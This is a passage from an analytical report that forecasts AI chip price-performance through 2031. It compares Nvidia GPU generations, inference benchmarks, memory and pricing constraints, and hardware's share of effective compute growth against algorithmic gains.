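| FP16 speed from the V100 to Blackwell | 20 |

The first three factors multiply to about 53, and removing them leaves a 20-fold gain over seven years. Prices also rose, so FP16 speed per dollar increased only about sixfold from the V100 to the B200. That is 30% a year, or 3.6-fold in five years, and part of that gain came from putting two dies in each package. Scaled to five years in the same way, the 1,000-fold claim would be a 77-fold gain.

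### From the H100 to the GB300

The same problem affects the most recent data. On Epoch AI's index, the GB300 offers 2.33 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price. The index counts each chip's TPP (peak speed times bits) in its highest-scoring format. The choice makes no difference for the H100, which scores 15,840 in both FP16 and FP8. It does for the B300, which is the same processor as the GB300 sold for ordinary servers:

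- **FP16:** 2,250 × 16 = 36,000
- **FP8:** 4,500 × 8 = 36,000
- **FP4:** 14,000 × 4 = 56,000

The B300 runs FP4 about 3.1 times as fast as FP8, so its TPP is 56% higher in FP4 than in the other formats. Epoch AI's score for the GB300 evidently uses the higher FP4 figure. At about $43,000, the middle of Epoch AI's price range, a score of 2.33 requires a TPP of about 61,000, which the chip can reach only in FP4.

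The next table compares the H100 at $26,000 with the B300's specifications at the GB300's $43,000.

| Measure | H100 | B300 | Gain per chip | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,840 | 56,000 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| FP16 speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 990 | 2,250 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes/s) | 3.3 | 7.7 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Memory size (billion bytes) | 80 | 270 | 3.4 | 2.0 |

The TPP gain is slightly below Epoch AI's 2.33 because the GB300 runs a little faster than the B300. Removing the 56% bonus from Epoch AI's score gives 1.5, so the FP16 gain per dollar is 1.4- to 1.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, FP4 accounts for about half of the improvement in the index.

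The bonus has a large effect on a forecast. From an H100 bought in early 2023 to a GB300 bought in late 2025, performance per dollar rose 2.9-fold in TPP and 1.9-fold in FP16. If those rates continued for five years, the gains would be sevenfold in TPP and 3.1-fold in FP16. A buyer with no use for the extra FP4 speed would be better off with the GB200, which scores 1.76 in any of these formats. Ending the comparison with the GB200 gives a 4.2-fold gain over five years.

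Epoch AI's spending-weighted average changes too, because the GB300 accounted for more than half of spending in the last quarter of 2025. If the GB300's score is 1.5 and the other chips keep theirs, the average rises 2.1-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, instead of 2.5-fold. Annual growth is then 30% instead of 40%, and the five-year multiple is 3.7 instead of 5.4. Recent growth no longer looks exceptional at that rate, since the older estimate for leading data-centre hardware is also 30% a year.

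A forecast of inference compute should include at least some of the gain from FP4, because leading laboratories already use it for inference. The case for including it is weaker for training, which often needs more bits to keep a model accurate.

### Why generating text depends on memory

A language model handles a request in two phases. It first processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. Then it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again, along with its stored notes on the conversation so far, known as the KV cache. Ignoring the cache, the limit for a single user is:

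tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes of weights read per token

DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It divides most of its network into 256 "experts" per layer and sends each token to eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. In FP8 each parameter takes one byte, so each token requires reading 37 billion bytes. An H100 can read 3.3 trillion bytes a second, enough for 89 tokens. The model is too big for one chip, but when several chips divide the weights, the limit per chip is the same.

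Generating one token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 74 billion operations in total. An H100 can perform up to 1,980 trillion FP8 operations a second, enough for nearly 27,000 tokens a second. A chip that generates 89 tokens a second therefore uses about 0.3% of its peak speed.

Doubling the bandwidth would double this user's output, but a higher peak speed would not change it. The B300's bandwidth allows 208 tokens a second, 2.3 times as many as the H100's, or 1.4 times as many per dollar. Its FP4 peak helps only indirectly: 4-bit weights are half the size of 8-bit ones, so the chip reads half as many bytes. That doubles the output on any chip that can work with 4-bit weights, but it is another gain developers can make only once.

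Operators get more output from a chip by serving many users together, because each weight the chip fetches can then be used for several tokens. The gain is smaller for a model like R1, because different tokens go to different experts. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, report that a batch of 32 tokens activates about 50% to 60% of the experts in each layer. The chips then read around 370 billion bytes for the batch, or just under 12 billion per token, about a third as many as when serving one user. Larger batches reduce the bytes read per token further, until the users' KV caches fill the memory. Memory size therefore matters as well as bandwidth, and FLOP/s per dollar includes neither.

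### What independent benchmarks measured

InferenceX, formerly InferenceMAX, is an open-source benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs on nearly 1,000 GPUs. It measures how many tokens each chip produces at a given speed per user and divides the chip's hourly total cost of ownership by that output to get a cost per token. Nvidia and AMD supplied hardware and helped tune it, but the code and results are public.

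Patel and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell systems produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as systems from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, when each user received 40 tokens a second. At 116 tokens a second, the advantage was 65-fold. Both figures far exceed a threefold gain in five years, but the systems differ in their chips, memory, racks and, in some comparisons, number formats. The advantage is also largest at speeds that the H100 can barely reach, where it can serve only a few users at once.

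Narrower comparisons separate some of these causes. In the table, a value below 1 means the newer system produced fewer tokens per dollar. Each range covers different speeds per user.

| Comparison | Model | Tokens per dollar | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to GB200 rack | DeepSeek R1, FP8 | 7–20 times | Chip, memory and rack |
| H100 to B200 | DeepSeek R1, FP8 | 5–7 times | Chip and memory |
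| H100 to GB200 rack | gpt-oss 120B | 5–6 times | Chip, memory and rack |
| H200 to B300 | DeepSeek R1 | 0.9–2 times | Chip, with ample memory on both sides |
| B200 to GB200 rack | gpt-oss 120B, FP4 | 1.3–1.4 times | Rack |
| GB200 rack to GB300 rack | Kimi K2.5 family, FP4 | 0.8–0.9 times | Higher FP4 peak and more memory |

The second row comes closest to comparing the chips alone. At 71 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost $1.16 on the H100 and $0.17 on the B200, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Chip Comparison*. That is a 6.8-fold gain, even though the B200's FP8 speed and bandwidth are each less than two and a half times the H100's. The B200 also costs about 50% more to run.

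Memory size probably explains much of the difference. In FP8, R1's weights take up about 671 GB, but a server with eight H100s holds only 640 GB. The model must be split across at least two servers with a slow connection between them, and little memory is left for serving many users at once. A server with eight B200s holds 1,536 GB, so the model fits on one. A new chip can therefore be several times more useful for a particular model just because the model now fits, and that gain does not recur with later chips.

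The H200 supports this explanation, because it has the H100's processor with 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, the B300's tokens cost half as much as the H200's in the first of three tests and two thirds as much in the second. In the third, at the highest speed per user, they cost 17% more. The B300 may also have benefited from FP4, which the H200 lacks, so the gain from hardware alone could be smaller. However, SemiAnalysis uses costs from July 2026, when the H200 was no longer new. The gain would probably be larger if measured against what buyers paid for the H200 at launch.

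Rack design adds a gain that chip specifications don't show. An ordinary Nvidia server connects eight GPUs with fast links, while a GB200 rack connects 72 at 900 billion bytes a second each. Links between ordinary servers typically carry only 50 to 100 billion bytes a second per GPU. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar* uses an open OpenAI model to compare the B200 with the GB200, which has the same Blackwell die. At the lowest of three speeds, the rack cut the cost of a million tokens from $0.021 to $0.015.

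The rack helped more on R1, whose experts benefit from being spread over many chips. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* reports that, at about 100 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost $0.11 on the GB200 rack, roughly a third of the B200's cost at nearly the same speed. The H100's cost was $2.18. Patel and colleagues found that the rack's advantage over the B200 nearly vanished at 130 tokens a second, because the small batches needed at that speed fit in one server.

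The total gain was smaller for OpenAI's gpt-oss model, which is small enough with 4-bit weights to avoid the H100's memory problem. At 113 tokens a second per user, SemiAnalysis measured 42,816 tokens a second per chip on the GB200 rack and 5,280 on the H100. The GB200 rack produced eight times the output per chip for 1.6 times the hourly cost, or about five times as many tokens per dollar.

The GB300's large gain in FP4 performance did not lower the cost per token in these tests. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*, which covers a family of trillion-parameter Chinese models, the GB300 cost 10% to 18% more per token than the GB200, even though both ran in FP4. The newer chips did worse on long coding-style tasks with DeepSeek's V4 Pro model, where the B300 cost 47% more per token than the B200 and the GB300 54% more, according to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic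 Inference Costs*. These results are what one would expect if memory bandwidth limits speed, because the newer chips have the same bandwidth as their predecessors and cost more per hour. Software for the newer chips may still improve, but for now the results favour the FP16 version of the index over the TPP version.

Software can change the cost of a token more than a new generation of chips does. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* shows the B300 running DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model at 56% lower cost than on 2 October, a 2.3-fold gain on the same chip. Patel and colleagues also tested multi-token prediction, in which a model drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them together, so it reads its weights less often. In one set-up with R1, this cut the cost of a million tokens from $0.251 to $0.057. By contrast, the H200's results on one well-tuned set-up did not change in four months,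 because the software was already close to the chip's limit. Comparisons made soon after a launch can therefore understate the new chip's price-performance. A forecaster who treats the whole fall in token costs as hardware progress, and then adds a separate allowance for algorithmic efficiency, counts the software gains twice.

All of these benchmarks measure inference. Training processes many tokens at once and reuses each weight for all of them, so it depends more on arithmetic and less on memory bandwidth. Peak speed in the format developers train in is a better guide to how much training a budget buys. In FP16 or FP8, the GB200 offers about 1.8 times as much peak speed per dollar as the H100 at its 2025 price, and the GB300 offers about 1.5 times as much.

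## Whether the sources of improvement will last into the early 2030s

A five-year forecast made in late 2026 runs to late 2031. The trends behind it mix several kinds of improvement, and some have much less left to give than others. Nvidia's progress since the arrival of tensor cores shows the mix. The V100 of 2017 had 21 billion transistors, and Blackwell had about 210 billion seven years later. Peak FP16 speed rose 18-fold over the same period, which splits roughly into:

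18 = 2 (silicon area) × 5 (transistors per unit of area) × 1.8 (speed per transistor)

Density therefore grew about 26% a year. Speed per transistor, which depends on design and clock speed, grew about 9% a year. Lower-precision formats and faster memory added gains that are not included in FP16 speed.

### Smaller transistors

At 26% a year, transistor density alone would triple in five years. Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, moves to a 3 nm process and has 336 billion transistors, 60% more than Blackwell (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin*). Rubin also uses some extra silicon, so its density rose by less than 60%.

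Chipmakers plan further nodes, called 2 nm and 1.4 nm, partly using new lithography machines that print finer patterns. One forum forecast puts density growth at 10% to 20% a year, a gain of 1.6- to 2.5-fold in five years. If speed per transistor also keeps growing at about 10% a year, a given area of silicon would become 2.6 to 4 times as fast. Threefold is within that range, but price-performance would improve by less than speed if the price of that area rose.

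In 2022, Epoch AI forecast that GPUs would stop getting faster sometime between 2027 and 2035, assuming transistors can't shrink below roughly the size of a silicon atom. It modelled how speed depends on transistor size and the number of cores, and put the ceiling at 100 to 1,000 trillion FP32 operations a second. The forecast window opens in 2027, and Nvidia is still adding transistors. But the forecast covers ordinary FP32 arithmetic, while most of Nvidia's recent gains came from tensor cores working at 8 or 4 bits, so the plateau Epoch AI described would not necessarily stop those gains.

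The limits on energy efficiency are further away. Epoch AI researchers later added up the minimum energy needed to switch transistors, charge the wires between them and make up for leakage. Their central estimate for the most efficient possible chip of the current kind is 4.7 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule. Rubin performs 35 × 10^15 operations a second at 2,300 watts, or about 1.5 × 10^13 per joule, some 300 times below that limit. If efficiency tripled every five years, chips would take about 26 years to reach it. Funding is likely to run short before then, since each new node needs more expensive factories.

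### More silicon in each package

A lithography machine projects a chip's pattern through a mask, and the size of the mask limits the size of the chip. Nvidia's largest dies had nearly reached that limit by the H100, so Nvidia joined two dies in one package for Blackwell. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* notes that Nvidia had already put several dies on one board in the 2010s, but with a much slower connection between them.

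Adding dies to each package can continue for several generations, but it raises speed much more than price-performance. A second die costs about as much as the first, so the buyer gains per dollar only if the dies share something expensive or the designer uses the split to free up space. Rubin frees up space. It keeps Blackwell's two full-size dies and eight stacks of memory but moves the circuits for outside connections onto separate small chips, which helped Nvidia increase the number of processing units from 160 to 224.

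The next step is Rubin Ultra, which has twice as many GPU packages per rack as Vera Rubin. Systems are due in the second half of 2028, and reported prices range from $7 million to $8.8 million per rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*. The same article puts a Vera Rubin rack at $5 million to $7 million. At the midpoints, the price per package would fall by about a third, before counting any gain in speed. However, these are early figures for a chip whose design wasn't finished.

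### Specialised circuits

Rubin doesn't introduce a format below FP4. Instead, Nvidia doubled the width of the tensor cores for FP4 and FP8 and left it unchanged for FP16. Chu and colleagues break down the gain in FP4 speed over the GB200 as follows:

3.5 = 1.4 (more processing units) × 2 (wider tensor cores) × 1.25 (higher clock speed)

From Blackwell to Rubin, FP16 speed rose only 1.6-fold, the same as the number of transistors, so FP16 speed per transistor didn't improve. Developers who can use fewer bits gained more, because FP8 went from twice as fast as FP16 on Blackwell to more than four times as fast on Rubin. Nvidia can shift the balance further toward lower precision, but the benefit shrinks once most AI work already runs in 8 or 4 bits.

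Sparsity has not been a lasting source either. Chu and colleagues report that programmers basically ignored Nvidia's earlier scheme, which required a fixed pattern of zeros. Rubin skips whatever zeros it finds in the data. Nvidia uses this to advertise 50 quadrillion FP4 operations a second, compared with 35 quadrillion for ordinary dense work. The real speedup depends on how many zeros there are, and many engineers doubt it will be large.

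Another option is to build different chips for the two phases of inference. Nvidia designed Rubin CPX for processing prompts, which depends less on bandwidth, and gave it cheaper GDDR7 memory instead of HBM. The idea still works technically, but the price of ordinary memory later rose sharply, GDDR7 lost much of its cost advantage, and Nvidia began to consider versions with HBM.

### Faster memory

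Rubin reads 22 trillion bytes a second from its memory, 2.75 times as many as Blackwell. A new generation of high-bandwidth memory, HBM4, doubles the width of the connection to each stack, and faster signalling accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.4. This is a large jump in memory bandwidth, which has improved more slowly per dollar than the rest of the chip.

Nvidia originally announced a memory bandwidth of 13 trillion bytes a second for Rubin. It later raised the target to catch up with AMD's chip, and asked memory makers for signalling speeds well above the industry standard. Chu and colleagues expected the first shipments to reach only about 20 trillion bytes a second, because the memory makers were struggling to meet the request. Rubin has 288 GB of memory, the same as the GB300.

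So far, competition seems to be pushing Nvidia to make faster chips rather than cheaper ones. The company raised Rubin's power rating from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts to stay ahead of AMD, according to reports cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*.

### Margins and the cost of the whole data centre

Some forum forecasters expect computation per dollar to grow by a factor of 1.4 or 1.5 a year, counting the cost of the whole data centre and not just the chip. Those rates give gains of 5.4-fold and 7.6-fold over five years.

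One argument that price-performance will grow by a factor of 1.4 a year combines three gains. Speed per unit of silicon area grows by a factor of 1.25 a year, manufacturing gets 5% more efficient each year, and Nvidia's prices fall fourfold as its margin disappears, which adds about 7% a year when spread over the two decades to 2045. Together these give 1.25 × 1.05 × 1.07 = 1.4. Without the fall in margin, the rate is 1.31, or 3.9-fold in five years, so even this optimistic forecast gets only somewhat above threefold from technology alone.

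The margin also matters less for a whole data centre than for a chip. By one breakdown, Nvidia's products account for $22 billion of the roughly $50 billion cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre. If their price fell fourfold and nothing else changed, the total would drop to $33.5 billion, a one-time 1.5-fold gain. A margin of zero is unrealistic anyway. Tom's Hardware reports that when an analyst asked Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, whether the company would accept lower margins to defend its market share against custom chips, she avoided a direct answer.

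The case for 1.5 assumes that better packaging and falling margins will keep the cost of whole data centres improving faster than chips alone until a little after 2030. A common objection is that chip progress depends on growing research budgets, which depend on growing sales, so it would slow if spending on AI levelled off. That is a serious worry for the 2030s but not for the next year or two, because Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75% in its next fiscal year.

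### Vera Rubin against Blackwell

Nvidia sells Rubin mainly in a rack called Vera Rubin NVL72, which combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 Vera CPUs. The table uses peak speeds without sparsity and starts from the specifications and ratios that Chu and colleagues give.

| Measure, per GPU | GB200 | GB300 | Vera Rubin | Gain over GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 10,000 | 15,000 | 35,000 | 2.3 |
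| FP8 speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 17,500 | 3.5 |
| FP16 speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 2,500 | 2,500 | 4,000 | 1.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes/s) | 8 | 8 | 22 | 2.75 |

Nvidia has not confirmed any rack prices, so the gain per dollar depends on whose estimate is right. Morgan Stanley put the Vera Rubin rack at $7.8 million, including $55,000 per GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*. Narahari (2026) reports in *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027* that the bank put the GB300 rack at $3.99 million, with GPUs making up about 63% of that. This implies roughly $35,000 per GPU, somewhat below Epoch AI's range for the same chip. Chu and colleagues estimated in February that the capital cost per GPU, which also covers equipment outside the rack, would be about 45% higher for Vera Rubin than for the GB300.

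The next table compares all of these in FP4. The annual rates assume 15 months between the two products, from mid-2025 to autumn 2026.

| Price used | GB300 | Vera Rubin | FP4 gain per dollar | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack (Morgan Stanley) | $3.99 million | $7.8 million | 1.2 | 15% |
| GPU (Morgan Stanley) | $35,000 | $55,000 | 1.5 | 37% |
| Capital cost per GPU (Chu and colleagues) | | 45% higher | 1.6 | 46% |
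| GPU (Epoch AI for GB300, Morgan Stanley for Rubin) | $43,000 | $55,000 | 1.8 | 62% |
| Rack (Tom's Hardware's source) | $6–6.5 million | $5–7 million | 2.4 | 103% |

Tripling in five years requires a gain of 24.6% a year, and only the first row falls short. The rack price in that row includes about $1 million of flash storage, which the GB200 rack almost entirely lacked. If the GB300 rack also lacked it, excluding the storage would raise the gain to 1.4-fold, or 29% a year. Wallstreetcn's *Not Just Memory, Nearly All Components Are Seeing Price Hikes* (2026) adds that the price could fall to $6.7 million if cloud companies bought the memory modules themselves, though they would then pay for the modules separately.

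The last row seems to overstate the gain, because its GB300 price is more than 50% above Morgan Stanley's. Comparing Vera Rubin with the GB200 avoids that disagreement. The same source quoted $2.8 million to $3.4 million for a GB200 rack. At the midpoints of the quoted prices, the rack price has roughly doubled while FP4 speed has risen 3.5-fold, so price-performance has improved 1.8-fold in about 1.8 years, or 39% a year. The rate is 21% a year with the least favourable quotes and 62% with the most favourable.

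The number format matters at least as much as the price. At Morgan Stanley's rack prices, speed per dollar is 1.8 times the GB300's in FP8 but 18% lower than the GB300's in FP16. Memory bandwidth per dollar rises 1.4-fold in little over a year, about as much as it used to rise in five years.

### The 2027 price increases

Bloomberg first reported the price increases planned for early 2027, in an article Fortune reprinted as *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026). Its unnamed sources described notices that contract manufacturers had sent to large data-centre operators. The increases exceed 15% in many cases and vary with the chip generation and the amount of memory. Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment. Narahari cites a separate report by The Information that put the increase at around 17%, which amounts to at least $5 billion for a one-gigawatt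 data centre.

A 15% increase would raise Morgan Stanley's price estimate for a Vera Rubin rack to about $9 million. The research firm Bernstein has warned of $9.1 million, according to a headline linked in Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*. At $9 million, a dollar would buy only 4% more FP4 speed than it did with a GB300 at its old price. This may be too pessimistic, because Morgan Stanley's estimate from May already included much higher memory costs, so adding the full 15% could count some of them twice. The same increase would reduce the gain over the GB200 to 1.6-fold by early 2027, or 23% a year, which is just short of the pace needed for a threefold gain in five years.

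In February, Chu and colleagues expected Nvidia's bulk purchasing to protect its customers from spikes in memory prices. They assumed that Nvidia paid $6.77 per gigabyte for the memory attached to its CPUs, when the market contract price was $10.63. Nvidia did protect its customers for a time. Kress said in November that Nvidia had absorbed higher costs to honour existing orders, but the company plans new prices for its next fiscal year, which starts in late January 2027.

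### What Nvidia claims about cost per token

Nvidia claimed when it launched the Rubin platform in January 2026 that the cost of generating a token would fall by up to a factor of ten compared with Blackwell. Over the 1.8 years since the GB200, that would be about a 3.6-fold improvement a year. Peak FP4 speed per dollar rose only about 1.8-fold, so the remaining factor of more than five would have to come from faster memory, links between GPUs with twice the bandwidth, and better software. The tenfold figure also applies to the most favourable workload, and tests of Blackwell against the H100 showed that gains that large can depend on the choice of model. Nvidia's figure is therefore a poor basis for a general five-year forecast.

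Nvidia's management also said in November that token prices had fallen by about 60% since May, according to ETV Bharat's *Nvidia Earnings Report* (2026). A dollar therefore bought about 2.5 times as many tokens as it had six months earlier. Vera Rubin racks had only just begun to ship, so they can explain little of the drop. Cheaper models, better software and price competition between AI companies are more likely causes, and none of them is a hardware improvement.

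### Memory, packaging and power

Memory is the tightest constraint. HBM uses about four times as much wafer area as the same amount of ordinary DRAM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* (2026). The article cites analysts' projections that DRAM contract prices would rise 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026 and another 58% to 63% in the second, which would triple the price in half a year.

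TrendForce expects server DRAM prices to keep rising through the second half of 2027, though more slowly, according to Narahari. TrendForce also forecasts that the supply of server memory modules will grow by 15% to 20% in 2027, more slowly than server shipments. Narahari writes for a company that rents out GPUs and has an interest in warning of higher prices, but the forecast fits Micron's plans, under which most new factory space won't be ready until late 2028 or later.

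Nvidia is buying as though supply will stay tight for years. Its commitments to suppliers reached $390 billion in October, up from $119 billion six months earlier, and Tom's Hardware reports that multiyear memory contracts account for most of the latest increase. Of the total, $203 billion falls in the fiscal year that covers most of 2027, $92 billion in the next, and $26 billion after that. NDTV Profit quotes Kress saying the supply agreements run to the end of the decade. Such contracts help Nvidia get the parts it needs, and some recent memory contracts include a price ceiling. But if market prices collapse, a buyer that has agreed on prices for several years may have to wait to benefit.

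The evidence on packaging is less clear. Narahari reports that TSMC's advanced packaging capacity is sold out, while Kress said that Nvidia has secured what it needs. If both are right, the shortage mainly hurts Nvidia's rivals, which would weaken the competition that might otherwise bring prices down.

Power limits how many chips a site can run, but it adds little to the cost of each one. At an assumed eight cents per kilowatt-hour, a Rubin GPU running at 2.3 kilowatts all year uses about $1,600 of electricity, or 3% of its $55,000 price. Where power is scarce, though, operators will pay more for efficient chips. At full power, Rubin does 1.4 times as many FP4 operations per watt as the GB300. At its 1.8-kilowatt setting, it would do up to 1.8 times as many as the GB300, if Nvidia is right that Rubin can still reach the same peak speed. Chu and colleagues report that several large cloud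 companies and AI laboratories run their GPUs below full power to get more computation per watt.

### If the first two years bring no gain

Someone who buys Vera Rubin in late 2026 could realistically see no improvement in price-performance for two years, because Rubin Ultra isn't due until the second half of 2028 and the price of the current rack is about to rise. A buyer who starts from Blackwell is better off because the move to Rubin falls within the forecast period.

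If price-performance has changed by a factor G by late 2028, the annual growth g needed to reach threefold in the remaining three years is:

g = (3 / G)^(1/3) − 1

| Price-performance in late 2028 (late 2026 = 1) | Annual gain needed until late 2031 |
|---|---|
| 0.87 (same chip, prices up 15%) | 51% |
| 1.0 | 44% |
| 1.2 | 36% |
| 1.5 | 26% |

After two flat years, price-performance would have to grow 44% a year for the remaining three to reach a threefold gain. That is close to the 49% Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025, and well above its longer-run estimate of 30%. Three years at 30% would bring only a 2.2-fold gain.

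An end to the shortage would make the target much easier to reach. If it lowered prices by a quarter between late 2028 and late 2031, better technology would have to supply only a 2.25-fold gain over those three years, or 31% a year. Much therefore depends on whether the memory factories due from late 2028 open on time and whether demand for AI chips has outgrown them by then.

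## How much of the growth in AI compute comes from better hardware

Better hardware is only one source of the growth in AI compute. Developers also spend more each year and find algorithms that need less arithmetic.

A developer's physical computation is the product of four factors:

computation = hardware spending × price-performance × seconds of use × share of peak speed achieved

Effective compute also counts algorithmic efficiency, the reduction in computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance:

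effective compute = computation × gain in algorithmic efficiency

A new training method that needs a third of the computation to produce an equally good model helps a developer as much as tripling the number of chips would.

### Hardware's share of a 729-fold gain

Suppose that price-performance triples in five years, algorithms become three times as efficient every year, and the developer's budget stays flat. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 3 × 3^5 = 3 × 243 = 729.

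Because the factors multiply, their contributions add up only in logarithms. Hardware's share is ln 3 / ln 729, or exactly one sixth. The total is 9.5 doublings, with 1.6 from hardware and 7.9 from algorithms. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

| Hardware gain over five years | Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in spending per year | Effective compute after five years | Hardware's share (in logarithms) |
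|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | none | 729 times | 17% |
| 2 times | 3 times | none | 486 times | 11% |
| 7.3 times | 3 times | none | 1,770 times | 27% |
| 3 times | 1.7 times | none | 43 times | 29% |
| 3 times | 10 times | none | 300,000 times | 9% |
| 3 times | 3 times | 1.9 times | 18,000 times | 11% |
| 3 times | none | 1.9 times | 74 times | 26% |

Hardware accounts for less than a third of the growth in every row. The algorithmic rate matters far more to a forecast of effective compute than the hardware figure does, because it compounds every year. Raising it from 3 to 3.3 times a year has the same effect over five years as raising the total hardware gain from 3 to 4.8 times.

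### What went into the largest AI supercomputers

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public data on about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started operating. Each year, the 16-bit speed of these systems grew by a factor of 2.5 (90% interval 2.4 to 2.7), their hardware cost in constant dollars grew by a factor of 1.9, and their power needs doubled.

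Dividing growth in speed by growth in cost gives the gain in price-performance:

2.5 / 1.9 = 1.32 times a year, or 3.9 times in five years

In logarithms, higher spending accounts for 70% of the growth in speed and better price-performance for 30%.

Pilz and colleagues also split the growth into 1.6 times as many chips a year and 1.6 times as much speed per chip. This split suggests that better chips account for half of the growth, which overstates their share because the faster chips also cost more. Hardware cost per chip rose by about 19% a year (1.9 / 1.6), which offset much of the gain in speed. The gain in speed per chip also reflects the owners' choice to buy leading chips, since AI chips in general improved by only 1.38 times a year in FP16.

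The growth rate of 2.5 times a year is for the top ten systems, and comparing only the fastest system at each date gives a lower rate. In January 2019 the fastest was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 V100s. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s. Colossus had 7.2 times as many chips and each was 7.9 times as fast, so the gain was 57-fold in a little over six years, or about 1.9 times a year. At 2.5 times a year, the gain would have been nearly 300-fold. Summit was unusually powerful for its time, and several other machines from 2017 and 2018 also lie well above the later trend. The researchers can't tell whether this pattern is real or due to a gap in their data, which cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

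If the trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts. It would be 100 times as fast as Colossus at about 29 times the cost, which implies a 3.5-fold gain in price-performance over five and a quarter years, slightly more than the threefold baseline.

Better hardware accounts for even less of the growth in memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a March 2026 finding that the combined memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips has grown 4.1 times a year. Bandwidth per dollar on Nvidia's data-centre chips has improved by about 8% a year. If that rate held over the same period, it would account for about 5% of the growth, and almost all the rest would come from buying more chips.

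The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the speed of the leading company-owned supercomputers has grown 2.7-fold a year. Developers must have made up the difference in other ways, such as running their chips for longer or using more of each chip's capacity.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Dean starts from factory output instead of budgets. His unit is the H100-equivalent, which is any mix of AI chips with the same TPP as one H100. He expected the world's stock to grow from 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, or about 2.25 times a year:

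2.25 ≈ 1.35 (chip efficiency) × 1.65 (chip production)

Chip efficiency here means processing performance per unit of chip area. Production means the total area of AI chips made each year. Dean thought advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory would limit production. He expected capacity for each to double every year, then divided by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make. For 2027 he projected production of the equivalent of 25 million H100-sized chips, each 2.4 times as fast as an H100, or 60 million H100-equivalents.

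He also expected the leading AI company's share of the total to grow about 1.5 times a year, so its own compute would grow 2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4 times a year.

The 1.35 figure is separate from Dean's estimate that price-performance improves about 1.4 times a year. Together, the two figures imply that the price of a given area of finished chip falls by 3% to 4% a year, which looks doubtful now that memory and wafer prices are rising. Dean did expect price-performance to improve by only 1.2 times in 2027, because strong demand for chips would push prices up.

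If the leading company's computation grows by a factor of 3.4 a year, as he forecasts, and price-performance grows by a factor of 1.4, its spending has to grow by a factor of 2.4. On a logarithmic scale, hardware then supplies 27% of the growth in computation, close to the 30% in the supercomputer data. The 3.4 already includes the gain from cheaper hardware, so multiplying it by another 1.4 would count that gain twice.

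Dean calls his projected cost of an H100-equivalent a total cost of ownership, but it apparently covers only servers, networking and other computing equipment, not the building, cooling or power supply. The closest measured series is Epoch AI's spending-weighted average, which covers only chips and is in constant dollars.

| Year | Dean's cost per H100-equivalent | Implied gain in performance per dollar | Gain measured by Epoch AI |
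|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $50,000 | | |
| 2024 | $40,000 | 1.25 times | 1.23 times |
| 2025 | $25,000 | 1.6 times | 1.91 times |
| 2026 | $20,000 | 1.25 times | |
| 2027 | $15,000 | 1.33 times | |

Dean's forecast held up well through 2025, when prices fell somewhat faster than he expected. Whether it holds for 2026 depends on the number format. Morgan Stanley's estimate of $7.8 million for a Vera Rubin rack is about $12,000 per H100-equivalent in TPP, already below Dean's figure for 2027. In FP16 it is about $27,000, above his figure for 2025. He had expected Rubin to reach 6,000 trillion FP16 operations a second, but Nvidia delivered 4,000 trillion. These rack prices exclude the network that joins racks together, so the full cost is somewhat higher in either format.

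### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency from how much computation, or money, it takes to match an older result, because no specification sheet lists it.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues of MIT FutureTech wrote in a 2025 forum post that training efficiency is commonly estimated to improve about threefold a year. They estimate that inference efficiency improves 3- to 10-fold a year. They sort the sources of improvement into two groups. Some techniques reduce the number of parameters a model uses for each token, for example by training a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation). Others reduce the resources needed to run each parameter, for example by storing and reusing earlier calculations.

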